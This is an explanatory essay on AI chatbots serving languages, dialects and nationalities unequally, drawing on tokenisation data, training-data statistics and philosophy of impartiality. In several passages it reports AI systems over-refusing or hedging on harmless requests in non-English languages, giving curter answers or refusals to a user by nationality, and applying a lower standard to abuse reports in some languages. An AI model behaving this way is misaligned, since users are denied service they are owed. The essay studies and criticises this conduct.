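# Equal quality of AI service across languages, dialects and nationalities as a duty of impartiality

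## What equal service means and why AI systems serve languages unequally

Equal quality of service in artificial intelligence is the idea that a system open to the general public should serve all its users equally well, whatever language or dialect they use and whichever country they come from. Most of these systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Quality of service covers how accurate, safe and helpful the answers are, how much they cost and how long they take. One argument for a duty of equal service starts from role impartiality. This is the duty of judges, nurses and clerks at public counters not to let irrelevant facts about the people they serve affect the service, whatever their own private loyalties.

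Suppose four people ask the same chatbot how much paracetamol (Tylenol, to most Americans) an adult can safely take. The usual limit for a healthy adult is four grams in 24 hours, and a large overdose can destroy the liver.

The first writes in standard English. He is told the maximum dose, warned that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and advised to see a doctor if the pain lasts.

The second writes in African American English: "My head be hurting. How much Tylenol can I take?" Like any dialect, or variety of a language, it has its own regular grammar and vocabulary, and "be hurting" means the headaches keep coming back. A system that reads it as "my head hurts right now" will give the correct maximum dose but miss what a pharmacist would have noticed, that this person may be taking the drug night after night.

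The third asks in Swahili. She may get a good answer, or a fluent one that gives the wrong interval between doses. If she adds that she swallowed twenty tablets this morning, the system may not urgently advise her to go to hospital. If she pays by use, she also pays more, because the system splits her words into more pieces.

The fourth writes the same standard English as the first and mentions that she is Iranian. Her nationality doesn't affect the dose, but she might still get a shorter answer or a refusal.

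### Three different things

The Swahili speaker gets worse service because of a competence gap, which means the system is less able in one language or dialect than in another. The Iranian's case is differential treatment. The system has just answered the same question properly for someone else in the same language, so it could serve her equally well, but it responds to who she seems to be.

Country-specific rules are a separate case, because the right answer sometimes depends on the law, medical guideline or company policy where the user is. Brand names, tablet strengths and what a shop may sell without a prescription all vary, so a user in Nairobi and a user in Boston should get different answers when they ask what to buy. Giving both the Boston answer would treat them identically but serve the user in Nairobi badly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes this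 as a standard hazard of imported tools: a clinical system built elsewhere makes recommendations that do not fit local medical norms. Some country-specific rules are bad, as when a government orders silence on a subject, but better training data will not settle an argument about the rule itself.

When a service treats people of some nationalities worse, it is easy to confuse rules, differential treatment and lack of competence. If a company refused service to everyone in Iran because of sanctions law, that would be a rule, whether or not it is justified. If its AI system gave a curt answer to an Iranian living in Toronto, that would be differential treatment. A test can rule out lack of competence by keeping the language and the question the same and changing only the stated nationality. If the answer gets worse, lack of competence cannot be the reason.

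Dialect is a harder case because it affects how the question is worded and also hints at who is asking. The system might answer the headache question poorly because it misread the grammar or because it responded to the kind of person who seemed to be writing. One check is to have the system restate the question in standard English. If the restatement is correct but the dialect version still gets a worse answer, misunderstanding is not a good explanation.

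### How a competence gap arises

A language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next piece of a text, comparing the guess with what follows, and adjusting itself slightly. It learns material well when that material appears often. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of how models lose rare knowledge, that the expected size of the adjustment a fact produces is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the training text, and that later adjustments from common material can overwrite those from rare facts.

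The supply of text matters a great deal, and it is uneven across languages. According to the World Bank, English accounted for 42.6% of the addresses in Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web that many developers use, in February 2026. On Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and data, English made up about 61% of training datasets in June. Numbers of speakers do not explain this imbalance. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English has 18.5% of the world's speakers and 42.1% of web pages, Arabic has 4.1% and 0.7%, and Japanese has 1.5% and 5.6%. Japanese therefore has roughly twenty times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

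The usual term, low-resource language, means a language with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. The World Bank counts Swedish, Finnish and Catalan as high-resource and Hausa, Swahili and Zulu as low-resource, though Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria. Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, argues that the term's neutral sound hides the history of domination behind the shortage, and writes of "digitally marginalized" languages instead. The available text also tends to be of lower quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes web data in these languages as much noisier than English data.

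The web's mix of languages explains only part of the imbalance in training data, because developers do not use the web in its natural proportions. Most of them do not publish the mix they use, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had several open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) generate 100,000 stretches of text without a prompt, and counted the languages. English made up 92% for Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, against 43% in their sample of the web. The method is indirect, and they applied it to small versions of these models, but it ranked the languages in roughly the right order for Llama 2, whose real mix is public. If the estimates are roughly right, a good part of the imbalance comes from developers' choices.

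Dialects are underrepresented in training data for two reasons. First, people speak them more than they write them, so they are scarce online. The World Bank gives the example of Arabic, which models learn mainly in its formal written standard, although most daily conversation happens in Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine or Maghrebi varieties. Second, developers filter the text they collect, and Mor notes that these filters tend to remove African American English.

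#### Cutting text into tokens

Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, the pieces that the model reads and writes. Companies usually price a model's use by the token. Developers build the list of possible tokens from a sample of text. The most common method starts with single bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the sample, joins them into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches the length the developer chose. If the sample is mostly English, most of the new tokens will come from English text.

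"How much is it?" takes 15 bytes, one for each character. The Amharic equivalent, "ስንት ነው?" (*sint new?*), takes 17 because each of its five Ethiopic letters needs three bytes, and the space and question mark need one each. After the joins, the English comes to five tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. A list with no joins for Ethiopic letters would leave the Amharic at 17 tokens, but a list built from plenty of Amharic text could bring it down to three.

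Real tokenisers fall in between. Using GPT-5's tokeniser, *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.87 for Swahili and 8.97 for Amharic. Counts per word overstate the burden for Swahili, which puts into one word, *ninaweza*, what English says in two, "I can". Somide's cost estimates have the same problem because they assume that a thousand words carry the same content in every language. Comparing sentences with the same meaning is more reliable. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), content of about 20 words took about 26 tokens in English and 45 to 48 in Serbian written in Cyrillic, on Gemma 3's tokeniser. Serbian in Cyrillic needed only about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, so the alphabet explains the smaller part of the difference from English.

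Studies seem to disagree on how much the script itself affects token counts. Somide found script to be the main driver across African languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), which compared tokenisers on nine Asian languages, found that the choice of tokeniser explained most of the variation and that script had no significant effect of its own. Nine languages are too few to rule out a script effect, but the two results are broadly compatible, because an unfamiliar script greatly increases token counts when the tokeniser's list has few entries for it. For example, Google's Gemma 4 needs about three tokens per Amharic word, while GPT-5 needs nine. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) records that lists have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to 200,000 for OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025, which leaves more room for other languages if developers choose to use it that way.

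More tokens mean a higher bill, a slower answer and less room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It is less clear whether they also make the answers worse. Badhe and colleagues argue that they do, because a word split into fragments is harder to learn. In *Comparative analysis of subword tokenization approaches for Indian languages* (2025), for example, two of three methods split the Hindi word for diabetes, *madhumeh*, into *madhu*, which on its own means honey, and *meh*. Somide found no relation between token counts and a model's accuracy across 15 African languages, but such a small sample, tested on a single model, could easily miss a moderate effect. Wolof, which uses Latin letters and needs relatively few tokens, still suffers because models have very little Wolof text to learn from. Token counts seem to matter mainly for price, speed and context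 space, while accuracy seems to depend more on how much text is available.

#### Feedback and tests

The first round of training produces a model that can continue any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its own answers. Much of a chatbot's helpfulness comes from this second round, as do many of its safeguards, the training or filtering meant to stop it from giving harmful help. This round needs labelled examples, which cost money to make and are mostly in English. Mor points out that most languages are absent from the first round, and that the second covers even fewer.

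A safeguard learned from English examples can fail in two opposite ways in other languages. The system may not recognise a dangerous request in Swahili, or an emergency like the twenty tablets. It may also mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one and decline it, which is called over-refusal. Badhe and colleagues describe a related pattern in which models learn to hedge, abstain or give generic answers to unusual questions because feedback data concentrate on common cases.

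Finally, tests contribute to the gap indirectly, because developers improve what they measure. Most widely used tests are written in English and then translated, so they keep their American subject matter. One of the best known, MMLU, includes sections on US history and US law, as Takase and Honda note. Translation also introduces errors. A model can do well on a medical exam translated into Swahili without anyone having checked whether it understands how a mother in Dodoma describes a fever.

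### What carries over between languages

A model can use what it learns in one language to answer in another. A fact learned from English pages can come out in a Swahili answer, and so can a skill such as arithmetic. Without this transfer, models would be of little use in most languages. Takase and Honda found that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 solved maths problems posed in other languages best when told to reason in English, while Qwen's models, which were trained on a lot of Chinese text, did about as well reasoning in Chinese. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) offers some evidence from inside the models. It compared the internal features that a model activates for the same sentence in Latin and in Cyrillic letters, and found that a difference in token counts did not predict how far the features overlapped. That fits the idea that the features depend more on meaning than on spelling, though two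 alphabets for one language are an easier case than two languages.

The carry-over has limits, shown most clearly by Takase and Honda, who compared models with different amounts of Japanese training. On maths and general knowledge in Japanese, scores rose with the total computing used for training, whatever the language. On questions about Japanese culture, scores rose only with the computing used on Japanese text, and each doubling of it raised them by about the same amount. The trend lines fit loosely, and the study covers only Japanese, a well-resourced language. But the results suggest that the gap persists because a developer whose multilingual tests are mostly translated maths can keep improving its scores by training on more English.

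In the paracetamol question, the four-gram limit should carry over from English to Swahili, because it appears very often in English text and is the same everywhere. But the system has to learn from Swahili text, or from sources in Tanzania, what people there call the tablets and which local remedies they take with them. It also has to understand the question before it can use any of this knowledge.

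### How many people this concerns

If English has 18.5% of the world's speakers, more than four people in five are outside the best-served group. Many of them speak Spanish, Chinese or another language with plenty of text, so the share who are badly served is smaller. Mor reports that only a few tens of the world's roughly 7,000 languages count as high-resource. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the World Bank counts more than 400 million speakers of Arabic, whose everyday dialects are neglected.

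The main figures on AI use are by country, not by language. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries and eight times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries. In most of Sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one working-age person in ten used AI. Language plays some part in these gaps. The World Bank lists support for local languages, along with skills and connectivity, among the central barriers to public-facing government AI in poorer countries. But language cannot explain all of the difference, because digital skills are scarce in low-income countries and a five-gigabyte data package costs the average person there over 15% of their budget.

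*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that English-only datasets account for 79% of all dataset downloads developers have ever made from Hugging Face, but 68% of those made in November 2025. Most of the difference went to multilingual collections that include English. Arabic's share rose from 0.4% to 0.9%.

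## Does impartiality in a role require equal quality?

The Iranian in the paracetamol example has a clear complaint. The system could have given her the full answer but gave her a shorter one because of her nationality, which a clerk at a public counter must not do. The Swahili speaker's complaint is harder to classify. The system did as well as it could in her language, so one might say it served her badly without treating her unfairly.

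### Gert's definition

The American moral philosopher Bernard Gert proposed a definition precise enough to test this. His encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* (Gert, 2005) defines impartiality relative to a group of people, G, and a respect, R, meaning some kind of action. An agent A is impartial towards G in respect R if and only if A's actions of that kind "are not influenced at all by which member(s) of G" they benefit or harm. In the paracetamol case, A is the chatbot, R is the quality of its answers, and G is everyone who uses it.

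On this definition, a person is impartial only in a particular respect and towards a particular group. In one of Gert's examples, a teacher marks her pupils' exams impartially but favours the boys when she chooses who speaks in class. Two baseball umpires may both be impartial between the teams while one favours pitchers and the other favours batters, because they enjoy different kinds of game. Likewise, a chatbot can be impartial between Kenyans and Americans who write in English, but not between people who write in English and people who write in Swahili.

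Gert also rejects the common idea that impartiality means treating like cases alike. He imagines an umpire who sulks because nobody appreciates umpires, and who changes the strike zone (the area a pitch must cross to count against the batter) every three innings without caring which team gains. This umpire is bad at his job but still impartial. A chatbot that answers the same English question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday is inconsistent in the same way. The Swahili speaker's problem is different, because the bad answers go mostly to people like her.

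### Two readings of "influenced"

Whether the system is partial against her depends on what "influenced" means. On a causal reading, the asker's identity influences the answer if changing who asks the same question changes the answer. People who can ask only in Swahili get worse answers than people who can ask in English, so on this reading the system is not impartial between the two groups, regardless of how it works internally.

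Impartiality can also be read as a claim about reasons, so that an agent is partial only when it gives weight to a fact about people that should carry none. Brad Hooker, another moral philosopher, defends a version of this view in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*. He argues that to apply a rule impartially is to be "guided solely by the distinctions identified as relevant by the rule". His example is Ivan, who must reward workers in proportion to their contribution and counts strength for more than planning because he likes strong people. Ivan stays within reasonable interpretations of "contribution", but he is partial because his liking guides him. No such preference explains the wrong dosing interval in Swahili. Training pushed the system towards the same correct answer in both languages but fell short in Swahili.

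Hooker's main objection to Gert is that many good rules require us to consider who benefits. A pharmacist rightly recommends a smaller dose for a child than for an adult, and a chatbot rightly names different brands in Nairobi and in Boston. The dosing rule gives nationality no such role, so the curt answer to the Iranian counts as partial on both readings. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have preferences, but Hooker's wording requires only that the stated nationality affects the answer when the rule gives it no role.

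The causal reading probably counts too many cases as partiality. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people with asthma and none with a certain rare enzyme disorder will serve her asthma patients better, but nobody would call her partial towards them.

The reasons reading can miss partiality that looks like incompetence. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examined how chatbots respond, in several languages, to accounts of coercive control, a pattern of abuse in which one partner dominates the other. The accounts gave no location. Excuses for the abuser more easily led the systems to stop recognising the abuse in some languages than in others, and the excuse that worked tended to be one that resonates in the setting the language suggests. The study takes this as a sign that the systems were inferring where the woman lived. If so, they were able to recognise the abuse but applied a lower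 standard in her case. A test across languages could easily record this differential treatment as a competence gap.

### A fair judge with a poor interpreter

An unprejudiced judge might hear two similar cases in which one defendant speaks the language of the court and the other depends on an interpreter who drops every third sentence. Unaware of the omissions, the judge acquits the first defendant and convicts the second on a garbled account of what he said. On the causal reading the judge was partial, because the verdicts would have been reversed if the two men had swapped languages. On the reasons reading he was impartial. Most people would probably call the judge impartial but still insist that the second man did not get a fair hearing.

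A real case resembled this one. Santo Cuscani, who had managed a restaurant in Newcastle upon Tyne, pleaded guilty to tax fraud in January 1996. His barrister told the judge that Cuscani's English was very poor and his Italian "very Southern", and the judge ordered an interpreter for the sentencing hearing, but none came. The barrister proposed to "make do and mend", and the judge agreed to rely on Cuscani's brother if needed. Nobody asked the brother to translate anything, and the judge sentenced Cuscani to four years in prison.

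In *Case of Cuscani v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Cuscani's right to a fair trial, although he had not accused the judge of bias. The judge knew of Cuscani's language difficulty, so he had to satisfy himself, after consulting Cuscani, that the absence of an interpreter would do no harm. Relying on the untested language skills of Cuscani's brother was not enough. The court did not need to find that an interpreter would have shortened the sentence, and it refused to speculate about this when it rejected his claim for lost earnings.

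So a judge can be impartial in Hooker's sense and still fail a person because of language, since impartiality is only one requirement of the role. The *Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*, an international code for judges, cites the treaty guarantee of a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal", which lists competence separately from impartiality. In the twelfth century, Maimonides likewise warned against appointing a judge for his looks, courage or family, because such a man will condemn the innocent out of ignorance rather than wickedness.

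Competence alone does not explain why the difference between the two defendants matters. The most useful explanation is a requirement that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls Equal Concern. Suppose a city must pave its residents' streets. Scanlon argues in *When Does Equality Matter?* that it would be wrong to repave rich districts more often than poor ones without some special justification, even if nobody is owed a particular standard of paving. Officials can violate this requirement without disliking anybody. In a later summary, *Precis of why does inequality matter?* (Scanlon, 2019), he lists "sheer laziness" among the possible causes.

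Equal Concern also brings the two readings closer together if we consider the company that built the system rather than the system itself. A model cannot choose to improve its Swahili mid-conversation, but its developer uses test results to decide which languages to buy text for and which errors to fix before release. If the developer would delay a release over wrong doses in English but goes ahead with the same error rate in Swahili, language is one of the reasons for its decision. The company may answer that it considered only the number of users, which is a real defence if it would also have released a product with that error rate for a small English-speaking market.

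### The official and the private person

A duty of impartiality in a role is much narrower than impartiality as a personal ethic. William Godwin, an English radical, argued in 1793 that in a fire one should save an archbishop whose books would benefit thousands before saving one's own mother. Few people live like this, and those who do may lose friends. In four studies reported in *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants thought that a strictly impartial person would be less loyal and make a worse friend and spouse.

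Someone who finds Godwin's view monstrous can still hold officials to strict impartiality. Hooker quotes John Cottingham, who defends favouring one's own family and friends, on why a judge may not decide a case in her cousin's favour out of loyalty, or a civil servant give a contract to his friend. They control the goods they hand out in trust for an institution, and Cottingham compares favouritism in office to feeding one's cat with someone else's cream. A clerk who puts her family first at home can therefore accept that she must treat strangers equally at work, and she will want other clerks to do the same when her own mother is in the queue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) notes that common-sense morality seems to require impartiality mostly in roles such as judge, umpire or representative of a public institution.

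People do not find the separation easy. The encyclopedia quotes James Griffin, who writes that partiality becomes part of a person, who cannot enter and leave it at will. Librarians promise equal service in their professional code, but *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), a study of AI in library enquiry services, describes an email audit of 24 academic libraries in England that found unequal service. Of six invented enquirers, the one with a Black African identity received the worst service. Such failures are a reason to check on officials rather than excuse them.

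A critic may answer that the impartial official is a local ideal too, a product of European bureaucracy that AI software now spreads elsewhere. Where people expect an official to look after his relatives, one who treats them like strangers may seem cold and disloyal. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went further and called impartiality "an idealist fiction", arguing that everyone reasons from some standpoint. Seyla Benhabib, a critic of the same tradition, objected that theories presented as universal have usually treated propertied white men as the standard human being.

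The historical part of this is doubtful. In the fifteenth century BC, the pharaoh Thutmose III told his chief judge to treat a man he knew like a man he did not know. In China in the third century BC, Han Fei compared the law to a plumb line that does not bend for men of high station. Under classical Islamic rules, a judge who speaks a language both litigants understand may not address one of them in a language the other cannot follow. These instructions were for judges, not for every clerk, and some judges probably didn't follow them. But they show that people in very different societies, including ones that took kinship very seriously, wanted judges to set it aside.

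Young's and Benhabib's criticisms are stronger, but they hardly count against a duty of equal service. A developer that treats the English speaker as the standard user, and everyone else as a special case, is doing what Benhabib describes. The remedy proposed by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen is "open" impartiality, which takes in the views of people outside one's own group. The objection still applies to what counts as good service. For instance, a developer in California cannot settle how bluntly to answer a question about a serious illness without asking people in Tanzania.

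### The argument

The case for a duty of equal quality can now do without the disputed word "impartial":

1. A developer that offers an assistant to the general public takes on a serving role towards everyone it invites to use it.
2. Whoever has a serving role owes the service to each person the role covers.
3. Whoever owes the same service to several people may not give some of them a worse one without a justification that fits the role.
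4. A person's language, dialect or nationality is not in itself such a justification, although it may change what the right answer is.
5. Assistants serve some people worse because of their language, dialect or nationality, and developers could narrow the difference at reasonable cost.
6. Therefore developers owe it to the people they serve worse to narrow the difference, as far as they can at reasonable cost.

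Scanlon's Equal Concern supplies the third premise. The first is the easiest to doubt, and a contrast from Scanlon's lecture shows how much depends on it. He cites male life expectancies of 74.2 years in the United States and 37.1 in Malawi. He finds it appalling that Malawians die so young, but he is not sure that the gap itself matters. He then cites 61 years for black men in the ten least healthy American counties, against 76.4 for white men in the ten healthiest. This gap does seem to matter, because public agencies have the same obligation to both groups and have presumably met it less fully for one of them. Scanlon doubts that people have obligations of this sort to everyone in the world.

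If nobody owes the Swahili speaker an assistant, her case resembles Malawi's, and the poor answers she gets are a reason to help her but not a case of unequal treatment. If one company offers the same assistant in Dar es Salaam and Boston, under one name and with the same assurances, her case looks more like that of the American counties. The second description fits today's large chatbots better, though less well where a company has never advertised or tested its product in a language that the model happens to produce.

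### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody can give equally good answers in every language and, since ought implies can, there is no duty to do so. This succeeds where text is scarce, which is why the fifth premise is limited to reasonable cost. Griffin expresses the principle behind it when he writes that norms are "cut to fit agents like us", but he was thinking of what a normal human being can bring herself to do. A company's reluctance to spend money is a different kind of limit. Scarcity is also only part of the cause, since developers choose how heavily to weight English, as Takase and Honda's estimates suggest. And some improvements need no new training text. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, increasingly draw on libraries of ready-made instructions called skills, which are mostly in English. *M-SQE* (2026) presents a method for picking out the reliable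 ones for users of other languages, and on tasks that involve using software tools, results improved most in Hindi and Swahili.

The next objection is that equally bad service would satisfy impartiality. This is true, since a system that told everyone the wrong dose would favour nobody, so the role must also demand competence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a court that gives every accused person a year in prison, guilty or innocent. The court treats everyone the same but ignores what each of them could rightly claim. Someone who asks about a dose can claim a correct answer, whatever other people get. Whether equality could ever justify levelling down, which means making the better served worse off, is a separate dispute about the choice of standard.

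A private firm has a good deal of freedom to choose its customers. Cottingham's argument about trust seems to support this, because a company's computers are its own to use for whomever it likes. The company may decide not to offer Swahili at all, as a restaurant may decide not to serve breakfast. But a restaurant that serves breakfast may not give some of its guests spoiled eggs, and a company that accepts a question in Swahili, perhaps charging more for the extra tokens, has already chosen that customer. Scanlon takes a similar view of public benefits that nobody is obliged to provide. According to a review in Philosophy Now, he holds that a society need not build swimming pools, but if it does, it must respect its members' equal interests in them.

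A company is not a society, so this is only an analogy. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a more direct argument. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. The paper argues that developers of AI assistants have similar duties to their users, because they control features on which users' interests depend, and that the strength of these duties depends partly on what the system is built for. On that view, the developer of a medical assistant owes users more than the developer of a toy that writes limericks. This reply to the objection is therefore strongest for systems that people consult about their health, money or rights, and fairly weak for systems like the toy. It also gives firms a reason to withdraw from languages they serve badly, which may leave speakers of those languages with no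 service at all.

If Kenya's government built an assistant for its citizens, the assistant could surely put their needs before those of Norwegians. Gert's definition allows this, since one is always impartial towards some group, and he denies that there is any impartial method for picking the group that morality requires. The group often depends on one's role. Hooker notes that officials of a country or a county must have the interests of all their constituents equally at heart, a duty that doesn't extend to everyone else. The same duty would forbid Kenya's assistant to give Kenyans who write in English better service than those who write in Luo. For Gert, the moral rules against deceiving and harming people protect all moral agents, so even if the assistant may refuse to serve a Norwegian, it may not mislead him about a dose of medicine.

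Finally, some users can switch to English. This is a fair answer for a Swedish engineer who writes it every day, since switching is only an inconvenience for her. But most people in the world do not speak English, and many who do would struggle to describe a pain in it. The British government made a similar argument in Strasbourg when it maintained that Cuscani's English was adequate. His barrister had said that they could "get by" in consultations, but the court did not think this was enough for a man who faced a heavy prison sentence.

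Switching also requires the user to know that the Swahili answer is worse, and she can't tell that from a fluent mistake. If she does find out, she may simply stop using the system. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of people who wrote persuasive texts with AI help in more than one language, warns that unaddressed gaps could drive multilingual users away. Changing to a better system can also cost money. In *Same violence, different answer*, DeepSeek and Qwen gave way most in Chinese, and they also had far looser limits on free use. If English works so much better, the system can switch for her, working the problem out in English and replying in Swahili.

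### What the model can do and what only the developer can do

By this argument, the duty falls on developers. It is doubtful that a language model can have duties of its own, but it makes sense to ask which part of the job can be done within a conversation, because a developer can train a model to do that part.

A model can avoid differential treatment by giving the Iranian user the answer it would have given anyone else. This takes no extra work, since by definition the model already has the better answer. Cottingham's point about trust applies straightforwardly here. Even if a company may do as it likes with its own resources, the model is distributing someone else's, and it has no favourites of its own to reward.

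It can also ask where a user lives when it does not know. A Chinese speaker with a question about a rental contract may live in Shanghai, Vancouver or Milan. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out that a system that infers the jurisdiction from the language may give her fluent, authoritative-sounding guidance that does not apply to her. Asking her first would prevent this. The system does not need to ask the woman who describes coercive control, because the answer should not depend on where she lives.

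A model could also tell the Swahili speaker that its medical answers are less reliable in her language, give the dose in figures, and ask her to check it against the packet. If she mentions the twenty tablets, it should tell her to go to hospital before anything else. But a model that is poor at Swahili may also be poor at detecting which of its Swahili answers are wrong, and if it attaches a warning to every reply, people will learn to skip it. A warning still leaves her with worse service, but it lets her protect herself, which matters a good deal when she would otherwise trust the answers too much.

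Only the developer can improve the service itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* traces differences in quality to choices ranging from the collection of web text to the gathering of feedback, all of which come before anyone uses the service. On the fiduciary account, the duty of care includes a duty to investigate. Applied to languages, this would mean that a developer should find out how well its assistant works in each language it offers, and could not use its failure to measure a gap as an excuse. Under the same account, developers must not make design choices that put their interest in keeping users engaged or earning money from them ahead of users' welfare.

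Users often reach a model through a third party, such as a hospital that puts a chatbot on its website. The British government argued in Cuscani's case that his own lawyers had chosen to carry on without an interpreter, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the conduct of a defence is essentially a matter between the defendant and his counsel. But the court still called the trial judge the "ultimate guardian of the fairness of the proceedings", because he was in charge of the hearing and knew about the problem. A hospital in Dodoma that knows its patients write in Swahili is in much the same position. It did not train the model, but it can have Swahili-speaking nurses test the answers before any patient relies on them, and refuse to use the system if the answers are not good enough.

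## Equal scores, a guaranteed minimum, or priority to the worst served

The nurses in Dodoma who test the chatbot's Swahili answers have to decide what counts as good enough. They could require answers as good as the English ones, or answers that meet a fixed standard regardless of how good the English ones are. The developer faces a harder version of this choice, because the money that would improve Swahili could instead improve English slightly for far more people. Philosophers have long argued about such choices, mostly in relation to income or health, and their main positions can be turned into rules for an AI system fairly easily.

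### Four standards

Let q(g) be the quality of service that group g receives, for instance the percentage of questions the system answers correctly in that group's language. Let n(g) be the number of users in the group, and let Σ mean the sum over all groups. A developer could aim at any of these:

- Parity: make the largest gap, max q(g) − min q(g), as small as possible.
- A floor: make q(g) ≥ t for every group, where t is some threshold.
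- Priority: maximise Σ n(g) × f(q(g)), where f rises with q(g) but ever more slowly, so that a point gained counts for more at a low score than at a high one.
- Greatest total benefit: maximise Σ n(g) × q(g).

Parity is the egalitarian standard, and some researchers treat it as the definition of fairness. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023), for example, defines a model as linguistically fair if its loss, a measure of its errors, is the same in every language.

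The idea of a guaranteed minimum comes from sufficientarianism, a view associated with the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He held that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), which finds critical problems in his arguments, he took "enough" to mean a level of reasonable contentment that may vary with a person's aims and circumstances, so a single threshold for all users is cruder than his standard.

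Utilitarians care only about the sum of benefits. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), contrasted this with the Priority View, that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". In an example he took from Thomas Nagel, a parent can move either to a city where their disabled child will get special treatment or to a suburb where their healthy child will flourish. The healthy child stands to gain more, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled one. Parfit pointed out that one can agree with Nagel without valuing equality at all. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Similarly, an AI that gives a wrong dose in Swahili does something just as bad whether or not it serves English speakers better.

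### One budget and three groups

Suppose a system serves three groups. Group A has 1,000 users and gets 92% accuracy, B has 500 users and gets 84%, and C has 100 users and gets 60%. The developer can improve accuracy for only one group, by 4 points for A, 6 for B or 20 for C. Alternatively, it could lower accuracy for A and B to 60%. In the table, a user-point is one point of accuracy for one user.

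| Option | A | B | C | Change in user-points | Largest gap | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve A | 96 | 84 | 60 | +4,000 | 36 | 60 |
| Improve B | 92 | 90 | 60 | +3,000 | 32 | 60 |
| Improve C | 92 | 84 | 80 | +2,000 | 12 | 80 |
| Cut everyone to 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | −44,000 | 0 | 60 |

A developer that wants the greatest total benefit will improve A, while one that has promised everybody at least 75% must improve C. Strict parity requires the cut, because only the cut closes the gap completely. If we rule out making anyone worse off, a developer seeking parity would also improve C.

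Under priority, the answer depends on the weights. One natural choice is to weight each point in inverse proportion to the group's present score. If A's weight is 1, B's is about 1.1 and C's about 1.5, so the weighted gains are 4,000 for A, about 3,300 for B and about 3,100 for C, and the developer should still improve A. An equally natural choice is to weight each point by the share of questions the system gets wrong, which is 8% for A, 16% for B and 40% for C. The weights are then 1, 2 and 5, the weighted gains are 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000, and the developer should improve C. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, it should improve B. Parfit admitted that his view doesn't specify how much priority the worse off should get and that we must use our judgement. A promise of "priority to the worst served" therefore commits a developer to very little until it publishes its weights.

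A guaranteed minimum is harder to apply when the budget can't bring everyone up to it. With a threshold of 85%, improving B would lift 500 people over the threshold, while improving C would lift nobody. A developer that wanted to lift as many people as possible over the threshold would choose B. If it wanted to minimize the total shortfall, it would choose C, because that leaves 1,000 user-points, compared with 2,500 after improving B.

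All of this arithmetic assumes that every point of accuracy is equally valuable. Parfit made a similar assumption about benefits, but he warned that equal amounts of a resource usually bring unequal benefits. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) likewise cautions that the relation between measured performance and usefulness may be complex and non-linear. An improvement from 60% to 80% accuracy is worth a lot to someone looking for the right government office, but it may be worth nothing to someone asking about medication doses, because a system that is wrong one time in five is still unsafe for medical use.

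### People or languages

Weighting by number of users, as the example does, also needs a defence. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* measures demand for language technology in two ways, by number of speakers and by counting each of about 6,500 languages equally. If A, B and C are languages and each counts once, the gains are 4, 6 and 20, so even maximising total benefit would mean improving C.

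Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, found that when no model is best in every language, researchers usually pick the one with the highest simple average. Researchers often don't defend this choice, though an average can hide very low scores in some languages. In one comparison discussed in the paper, on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R averaged 72.6 but scored 15.9 in its worst language, while MMTE averaged 72.3 and never fell below 43.1.

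Choudhury and Deshpande think it is a better compromise to choose the model whose lowest score is highest. They take this rule, known as max-min, from the American philosopher John Rawls. They call it prioritarian, but it is much more extreme than Parfit's view. Parfit would let a large enough gain for A outweigh a gain for C, which max-min never allows.

Max-min can be defended without special concern for the worst off. Suppose the developer doesn't know what share of its users will speak each language and wants the highest average accuracy it can guarantee whatever the shares are. In the worst case everyone speaks the language with the lowest score, so the developer can guarantee only that score. In the example, that is 80 if the developer improves C and 60 otherwise. Choudhury and Deshpande show that, in general, the max-min choice is also the most cautious utilitarian one. It is too cautious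 for a developer with good forecasts of who its users will be.

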